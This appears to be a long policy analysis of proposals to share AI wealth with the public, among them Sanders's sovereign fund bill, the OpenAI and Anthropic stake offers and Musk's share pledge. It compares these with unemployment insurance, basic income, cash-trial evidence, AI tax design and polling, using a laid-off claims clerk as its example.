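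The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also objects that the fund could weaken competition. Federal law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. The Sanders fund would have directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business, all working toward the same official goals. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but it would be hard to tell whether three boards voted the same way because of an agreement or because their directors had the same instructions.

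American Action Forum's *The Era of Fuzzy Boundaries* calls the plan "most likely, an illegal government taking of private property." The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. The bill therefore calls the transfer an excise tax, meaning a tax on an activity. Excise taxes are also exempt from the constitutional rule that direct taxes, such as a tax on land, be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Courts would have to decide whether taking half of a company's stock is really a tax on what the company does.

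DeHaven also rejects Sanders's comparison with Alaska and Norway, which built their funds with money from resources the government already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that the training data was also a public resource, "far more valuable than oil," although the books and songs in it mostly belonged to authors and publishers.

Bruce Schneier, who proposed the per-word AI Dividend with Raghavan, agrees with Sanders that the concentration of power is AI's most urgent risk. But *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reaches "a vastly different conclusion" about the remedy.

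Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But public ownership has support in both parties. By DeHaven's count, the Trump administration had taken or announced stakes or similar rights in more than 20 companies by June. Trump told reporters that giving the public a stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

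### Smaller offers from the companies

The bill's findings list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of a public AI fund, but Musk's quoted remark was about federal checks and didn't mention a fund. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that the public should own part of AI companies but he couldn't support a 50 percent stake. All three have since offered or discussed much smaller amounts.

| Plan | Who would control the shares | Who would receive cash | Value per person |
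|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders: 50 percent of large AI companies | A public commission | Everyone, if Congress approves payments and the fund has cash | Up to $1,029 a year |
| OpenAI: 5 percent of the company | The government or holders of children's accounts | Undecided | $125 in stock |
| Anthropic: 5 percent of the company, possibly rising | A company that Anthropic owns | Undecided | $294 in stock |
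| Musk: one SpaceX share for each child | Presumably the child's family | A family that sells the share | $146 in stock per child |

The stock values for OpenAI and Anthropic divide each stake equally among US residents, which neither company has promised to do.

### OpenAI's 5 percent stake

In July 2026, OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

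A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion. If a fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, each resident would get about $6 a year. If Anthropic and SpaceX also gave 5 percent, the three stakes would be worth roughly $240 billion, and the same payout rate would give each resident about $36 a year. Like Sanders's fund, this one would need a way to get cash from the shares.

Another option is to put the shares into Trump accounts, investment accounts for children that generally lock up the money until they turn 18. That would avoid arguments about annual spending, and the shares might grow in the meantime. But a 45-year-old who lost her job would receive nothing, and she couldn't normally spend the money in her child's account.

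A small stake also creates the conflict of interest that DeHaven describes. As Axios notes, the government would have a financial interest in the outcome when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a delay reduced the company's value by 10 percent, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. News of the talks came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model.

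One reason to be wary of voluntary gifts is that a company offering one to the government may hope for something in return. A tax passed by Congress treats competing companies alike. Trump was frank about the political benefit, saying that if Americans could share in AI's success, "they're going to like it better."

### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic announced its own fund on October 18, 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board can choose to add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $2 trillion, the fund would start with $100 billion in shares. If the company's value then reached $3 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7 percent, worth $210 billion.

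The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so neither the public nor the government would have any votes. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic argues that a limited liability company gives it more freedom than a charity would in choosing between kinds of giving. This structure also means the people the fund is supposed to benefit couldn't demand a payment or challenge how Anthropic used the money.

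Unlike Sanders, Anthropic connects the fund directly to lost work. In its announcement, Anthropic warns that AI could cause instability for many workers and mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" as something the fund might explore. If the fund paid out 5 percent of $100 billion each year, or $5 billion, an equal split among all residents would give each person about $15. Splitting the same amount among only the workers whose employers blamed AI for their job cuts from January to November 2026 would give each about $35,000.

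That would be far more useful to those workers than Sanders's $1,029. But it would require someone to decide whose job AI had taken, and Anthropic has promised no such payment. The money could just as well go to medical research or nonprofit groups. The offer also includes no claim that the company owes people for their data, so a writer would have no more right to the money than a warehouse worker.

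### Musk's share for every child

Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that companies give shares directly to the public. He then promised to give one of his own SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027, and called this "the first of many." *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) estimates that this would cost about $10.5 billion, based on a share price of $146.03 and 72 million people under 18. Musk hadn't said whether "kid" meant everyone under 18 or whether noncitizens would qualify.

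The gift would equal about 1.2 percent of Musk's wealth, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026). It would avoid political control, because millions of families would own the shares separately, and it wouldn't depend on a commission or Congress. But those families would have almost no influence over SpaceX, since each would own one or a few shares out of billions.

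A laid-off worker with two children would receive stock worth about $292 if the price held. She could sell it to pay a few bills, but probably not if the shares went into Trump accounts. SpaceX's chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, had already promised in July to put one share into each of 2 million such accounts. A laid-off worker without children would get nothing from either promise. To match Sanders's $1,029 a year for every child, Musk would have to give each child about seven shares annually, at a total cost of roughly $74 billion.

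### Royalty checks and a British fund

James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator who ran for the US Senate in Texas in 2026, has used the term "royalty checks" for payments to the public from AI. A royalty is a payment for using another person's property, so the term fits Sanders's data argument. It may also mislead people into expecting payments that rise with the use of their data, as a songwriter's royalties rise when more people play her songs. If everyone received the same check, the payment would be a dividend.

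Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the British Parliament, has proposed a public fund for Britain. A British fund would be harder to build than Sanders's because most of the leading AI developers are American, and Google DeepMind, the best-known one in London, belongs to Google's parent company. Britain could tax foreign companies' sales to British customers and invest the money, or it could buy AI shares at the market price, in which case taxpayers would bear the loss when prices fell. Paying each of Britain's 69 million people £1,000 a year from a 5 percent payout would require a fund of about £1.4 trillion, nearly half of what the British economy produces in a year.

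## How the proposals compare with basic income for a displaced worker

Suppose an American insurance company replaces a claims clerk with AI. She earned $60,000 a year, lives alone, has never published anything, and is out of work for the next 12 months. The table shows roughly what she would receive in that time from unemployment insurance, a basic income, and the main American plans that include a dollar figure.

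| Payment | First-year amount | Share of lost salary | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's income top-up | $35,000 | 58% | She has no other income |
| 3 percent tax on AI revenue, paid only to displaced workers | $27,600 | 46% | One payment for each job cut that employers blamed on AI in 2026 |
| Yang's payment to families | $15,000 | 25% | A person living alone counts as a family |
| Unemployment insurance | $3,300 to $15,000 | 6% to 25% | Depends on her state |
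| Basic income of $1,000 a month | $12,000 | 20% | Before the taxes that pay for it |
| Wage for data | $5,000 | 8% | AI makes up 10 percent of the economy, and everyone gets an equal share |
| Sanders's public fund | Up to $1,029 | 2% | AI companies are worth $14 trillion, and Congress approves the payment |
| Fee on each generated word | About $200 | 0.3% | Raghavan and Schneier's 2023 estimate |
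| Data Dividend Project | $20 to $100 | Under 0.2% | Yang's lower estimates |
| Anthropic's fund, shared equally | $15 | 0.03% | The fund pays out 5 percent of $100 billion |
| 3 percent tax on AI revenue, shared equally | $12 | 0.02% | OpenAI's and Anthropic's present revenue |
| OpenAI's 5 percent stake, shared equally | $6 | 0.01% | A public fund pays out 5 percent a year |

Sanders's payment would replace about six days of the worker's old salary, and the per-word fee would replace a little over one day. Even the data wage, which is based on very generous assumptions, is less than half of the basic income. The two largest payments go only to people who have low incomes or have lost their jobs.

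Unemployment insurance varies widely because states set their own rules. Most replace about half of a worker's weekly pay, up to a cap, for as long as 26 weeks. In New York, the clerk could collect about $577 a week, or $15,000 in total. California caps the benefit at $450 a week, so she would get $11,700 there. Florida pays at most $275 a week, and for only 12 weeks when unemployment is low, for a total of $3,300.

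New York's unemployment benefit is worth two and a half times as much per month as the basic income, but it stops after six months. If the clerk were out of work for two years, she would get $15,000 in unemployment benefits or $24,000 in basic income. A government could also pay both.

Only 26 percent of unemployed workers in 2022 had applied for unemployment benefits since leaving their last job, according to a government survey cited by Chao (2026) in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*. The rate is probably higher among laid-off workers, because the unemployed include people who quit, and they usually don't qualify. A basic income would reach people who didn't know they could claim benefits.

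### What it would cost to pay every adult

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, which is about 10 percent of GDP and more than individual income taxes raise.

This figure overstates the burden, because the people who pay for a basic income also receive it. *Public finance in the age of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), puts American consumption at about two-thirds of income. A tax on all consumption would need a rate of about 16 percent to cover the $3.24 trillion. If the clerk spent $30,000 before tax, she would pay $4,800 in tax and come out $7,200 ahead. Someone who spent $75,000 would break even, and anyone who spent more would lose. In practice, the rate would have to be higher, because governments usually exempt spending such as rent and medical care.

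### Who gets the money, and when

One objection to both an equal dividend and basic income is that very little of the money goes to people out of work. About 7 million Americans, or 2 percent of residents, are unemployed, so they would get about 2 cents of every dollar that Sanders's fund paid out.

A cheaper option is to pay every unemployed person $1,000 a month for as long as they look for work. At today's unemployment rate, this would cost about $84 billion a year, roughly a fortieth of the cost of the basic income. Nobody would have to decide whether AI had caused each layoff. The main drawback is that the clerk would lose the payment when she found a job. If she took part-time work at $1,500 a month, she would be only $500 better off, whereas she would keep a basic income whatever she earned.

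Paying people according to their data would be worse for a displaced worker than the table suggests. The $5,000 data wage is based on equal shares, but some of the 2019 simulations of data dividends produced very unequal ones. A clerk who has never published anything would probably get far less than the average, while a successful blogger with a secure job might get far more.

Money also has to arrive when people need it. *Right on Time* (2026), by the Economic Security Project, a group that campaigns for cash payments, argues that cash helps families most during transitions such as the loss of a job. It reports that nearly two-thirds of families lack the savings to cope with a drop in income and a jump in expenses at the same time.

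A fund that starts from nothing would be poorly suited to supporting displaced workers because it would take years to grow. Suppose the government saved the $3.9 billion a year from a 3 percent tax on AI revenue and earned 5 percent on it. After ten years the fund would hold about $49 billion, and a 5 percent payout would give each resident $7 a year, still less than the $12 a year from paying out the tax as it came in. Sanders's plan avoids the wait by taking the shares at once.

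AI can also reduce a worker's income without a layoff. Chao cites a study that found average wages fell by 4.5 percent at firms able to substitute AI for labor, relative to firms that couldn't. On a $60,000 salary, that is $2,700 a year. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover this loss, but a basic income would more than offset it for most people. Neither payment replaces the employer health insurance that many Americans lose along with their jobs.

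Wage insurance and retraining would help her return to work. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a job that pays less. If the clerk found work at $40,000 and the program covered half of the gap, she would get $10,000 a year while it lasted. Unlike unemployment insurance, it rewards her for taking a job, but she gets nothing from it if she can't find one. Retraining might help her find one, though Yang has a low opinion of government programs. Chao cites a Brookings estimate that 6.1 million clerical and administrative workers are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to find new jobs, so either program would have to be large.

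### A share of AI profits as insurance

The best argument for a public stake in AI is that it pays more if AI does more, which is the argument Bores makes for his warrants. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance for governments too, because the shares should gain value as wage taxes bring in less.

This insurance would be partial. If the AI companies in Sanders's fund tripled in value, the worker's payment would rise to about $3,100 a year. For the payment to match the basic income, the companies would have to be worth about $163 trillion, more than five times what the American economy produces in a year.

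If AI developers compete hard and sell their models cheaply, most of the money saved by replacing the clerk will go to the insurance company or its customers. A fund that owned shares across the whole stock market would receive part of the insurance company's profits, but a fund that owned only AI companies would not.

A public dividend from AI stocks also wouldn't protect workers against a crash in those stocks. If investors lost faith in the industry, data center builders and software engineers would lose their jobs while the dividend shrank. A basic income paid from general taxes would shrink less.

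### What the cash trials found

The OpenResearch study is the best American evidence on what people do with $1,000 a month. In the study, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), two nonprofit groups in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 people that amount for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The researchers assigned people at random, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the money. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with an average household income of about $29,900 when they were selected.

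The payments led people to work somewhat less:

- Recipients' income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's.
- The share of recipients in the labor market was 4.1 percentage points lower.
- Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much.
- For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

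Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The payments lengthened the average spell without work by 0.8 months, compared with an average of 7.8 months in the control group. But Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even small gains. This is disappointing for supporters of cash payments, who often hope that a laid-off worker will use the money to hold out for a better job.

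Recipients also felt better in the first year, but not in the second or third. They spent most of the money, and according to Mureithi, more than half of their extra spending went to essentials such as food, housing and transport. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is greater choice about how to live. That choice matters a lot to someone who can't pay her rent, even if it doesn't lead to a better job.

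The Bay Area program in the news in October 2026 paid about $1,300 a month for a year and was partly funded by Google. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviews Eli Tan, one of the New York Times reporters who followed the recipients. One mother of a toddler took in her own mother and sister, who slept on an air mattress and a couch while she attended community college. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first time. Tan calls these "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data." These examples show what the money meant to a few families, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how those families would have managed otherwise.

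The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) covers a separate Bay Area trial that had a control group. In the trial, 150 low-income residents received $1,000 a month for two years. At the end, 35 percent of recipients had more than $500 in savings, compared with 12 percent of the control group, and 16 percent reported going into debt, compared with 27 percent. Recipients also reported less psychological distress than the control group, but about as much trouble affording food.

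The Alameda evaluators found no detectable fall in hours worked, but this doesn't contradict the OpenResearch result. After two years, recipients in Alameda worked 2.4 hours a week less than the control group. This was a larger drop than in the OpenResearch study, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The comparison is also weaker because 42 of the 192 people chosen for payments never received any, and the evaluators had to adjust for them statistically.

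Results like these can produce very different headlines. Landry (2024), of the Jain Family Institute, found one headline saying cash "leaves the poor worse off" and another calling the same results proof of its "critical role in supporting families." Both have some basis in the findings, because a payment can make people more secure and also lead them to earn less.

### What short trials can't show

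A trial that lasts three years can't show what people would do with a payment for life. Few people would give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month, but more might retire early if they knew the money would continue. A permanent payment might also encourage longer training, since a worker could count on the money until she finished. Alaska's dividend is permanent, and economists found no fall in overall employment there, but the dividend pays only about a tenth as much.

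The trials also paid too few people to affect prices or wages. If every adult in Dallas had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents, and shops might hire more staff to meet the extra demand. The participants' taxes didn't rise to pay for the trials either. A national payment would raise taxes on people who are still working, and that could discourage work in ways the trials didn't measure.

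None of the trials tested cash as a remedy for mass displacement. The OpenResearch study took place while wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, so recipients who wanted a job had a fair chance of finding one. The clerk might be looking for work alongside thousands of other clerks. Her income has fallen by $60,000, whereas most participants received the money on top of what they already had.

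Korinek and Lockwood argue that if AI takes over much of what people do, the economy will lose less when someone chooses to work fewer hours. The fall in work that counts against basic income today might then be a minor drawback.

Researchers also know little about whether financial gains last after payments stop, according to a September newsletter from the UBI piloters network (2026). This gap matters more for temporary help than for a basic income, which is supposed to continue.

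### How different AI taxes affect investment

The effect of an AI tax on investment depends on what the government taxes. Korinek and Lockwood, like Vincent, favor taxing economic rents, which in theory doesn't deter investors. Taxing the normal return, the minimum investors would accept, makes some projects not worth building.

One way to tax only rents is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately but not the interest on its loans. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, its investors require a 10 percent return, and the tax rate is 30 percent. The deduction saves the company $30 million, so the investors put in a net $70 million. If the data center brings in $110 million a year later, the government takes $33 million and leaves $77 million, which gives the investors the 10 percent return they require. If it brings in $150 million,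 the government takes $45 million, and the investors still earn 50 percent.

A 30 percent cash-flow tax in effect makes the government a partner that pays 30 percent of a company's costs and gets 30 percent of its income. Sanders's plan would give the public half of each company without paying half of the costs, so it would discourage new investment more. But to treat gains and losses alike, a government with a cash-flow tax would have to pay companies that lose money, which would have meant large checks to OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

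| What the government taxes | Likely effect on investment |
|---|---|
| Rents | Little or none, if officials can identify them |
| Normal profits | Companies drop projects that would barely have paid |
| Computing power | Companies build fewer data centers |
| AI that businesses use | Firms switch to more expensive ways of doing the same work |
| AI that consumers use | Little, much like an ordinary sales tax |

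For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to consumers' use of AI, at least while people still do most of the spending in the economy. A value-added tax already works this way.

Exempting business use of AI is sound economics, but it fits badly with the politics of AI dividends. The insurance company that replaced the clerk would be exempt, while a student who pays for a chatbot would be taxed. Amodei's 3 percent tax and Casar's bill cover business use as well, which brings in more money and reaches the employers people are worried about. However, these taxes may also discourage uses of AI that make goods cheaper without replacing anyone.

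Korinek and Lockwood allow for an exception when it is hard to compensate workers directly. In that case, a tax on technology that replaces workers can push companies toward technology that helps workers. This stops working if AI becomes so capable that human labor is worth little either way. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point to other harms that AI can cause to outsiders, including pressure on local environments and risks from rapid development. Taxes can make companies take these harms into account, but a tax that succeeded would raise less revenue, as with Yang's tax on AI.

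*Position* (2026) argues for a token tax that cloud computing companies would collect where customers use the tokens. Countries that buy AI but don't produce it could then raise money from it too.

Korinek also has a tie to the industry, as an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Korinek and Lockwood disclose this in *Future tax policy* and say that Anthropic had no input into their analysis. Their approach would exempt much of Anthropic's business from a token tax, but the principle behind it is much older than the company.

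### Whether general taxes would do the job better

A payment tied to AI companies' profits, share prices or sales could change sharply from one year to the next, while a displaced worker's rent would not. The British magazine Prospect notes that countries often create sovereign wealth funds to manage a surplus or windfall. The US government runs a large deficit, so if it bought AI shares, it would in effect be borrowing to invest in a risky industry.

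General taxes spread the risk over the whole economy, but AI could weaken them too. According to Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, taxes on labor provide two-thirds of federal revenue. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that a tax on labor could raise, as a share of everything the economy produces:

Maximum revenue = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to workers, and *ε* measures how strongly they cut their hours when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, taxes on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output. If workers' share falls to 30 percent, the maximum is 26 percent, and collecting it would take a tax rate of 87 percent. American governments now raise about 25 percent of output from all taxes combined, so a country in that position could not keep relying mainly on taxing wages.

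Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption. People would pay the tax whether they live on wages, dividends or the sale of AI shares, so it would keep raising money as income moved from workers to investors. It also wouldn't require officials to define an AI company or count tokens. For the clerk, this is the most promising source of a large payment, because it could fund $1,000 a month now, while a tax on AI companies could not.

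Consumption taxes miss profits that AI companies keep reinvesting. If such reinvestment came to make up most of the economy, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how much people prefer money now to money later, and comes to about 4 percent a year. That is close to the 5 percent that Sanders would let Congress spend from his fund. Korinek and Lockwood also favor using tax revenue to build up public shareholdings early, which would cost the public more than Sanders's plan but wouldn't require taking half of any company.

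### Whether a visible link wins support

Supporters of data-linked income can accept the economists' case and still reply that voters would never approve a 16 percent consumption tax, but might approve a tax on AI companies if they believed those companies owed them something. Bloomberg Law's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* makes this kind of appeal, arguing that AI companies should share their gains because their models depend on other people's data.

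Polls show that charging AI companies is popular. In June 2026 the research firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 69 percent were in favor. When the question linked the policy to Sanders, support fell only to 64 percent, which suggests that it depends little on what people think of him.

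The dividend itself gets less support when people can choose among several policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate poll of 1,000 adults from June 3 to 8. Respondents were asked to check every idea "you would ask your state or federal policymakers to adopt to address AI." One option was to "tax AI companies and data centers" and return the money through "an AI dividend payment to all Americans."

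| Policy | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI dividend paid from taxes on AI companies and data centers | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| No more tax breaks for data centers | 35.9% |
| Student loan payments that depend on income and employment | 24.5% |
| A ban on AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The dividend came first, though only 39.9 percent of people chose it. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, its lead over retraining and unemployment benefits may be due to chance. People tend to check fewer items on a list than they would approve one at a time, so the 39.9 percent isn't directly comparable with the 69 percent for Sanders's stock transfer.

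Another poll, which Chao cites, found that 58 percent of voters thought the government's top priority should be providing displaced workers with new jobs and basic needs such as health care, even if this limited tech companies' profits from AI. This result shows support for making the industry pay for jobs and basic needs rather than for a dividend.

None of these results shows that the data argument itself persuades people. The option in Verasight's list doesn't mention data, and people may like it because they distrust large technology companies or expect someone else to pay. A proper test would randomly assign people to three groups and offer each the same payment. For the first group, AI companies would fund it because they used people's data. For the second, the same companies would fund it, with no mention of data. For the third, it would come from general taxes.

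A poll also can't show whether support would last. Social Security, which has paid retired Americans since the 1930s, is a good precedent for visibly linking benefits to contributions, because workers see the tax on their pay and feel they have earned the benefit. But their payments depend on their own work record, whereas the clerk would get the same AI dividend as someone who had never gone online.

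Tying support for the unemployed to AI could make that support less secure. The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* quotes the journalist Oshan Jarow, who warns that enthusiasm for basic income could fade if the AI boom collapses or the predicted job losses never come. Jarow thinks supporters of basic income "might be better off severing ties with speculations about AI altogether." If Congress had justified the clerk's payment as a share of AI's success, the payment would be hard to defend after a crash, when she might need it most.
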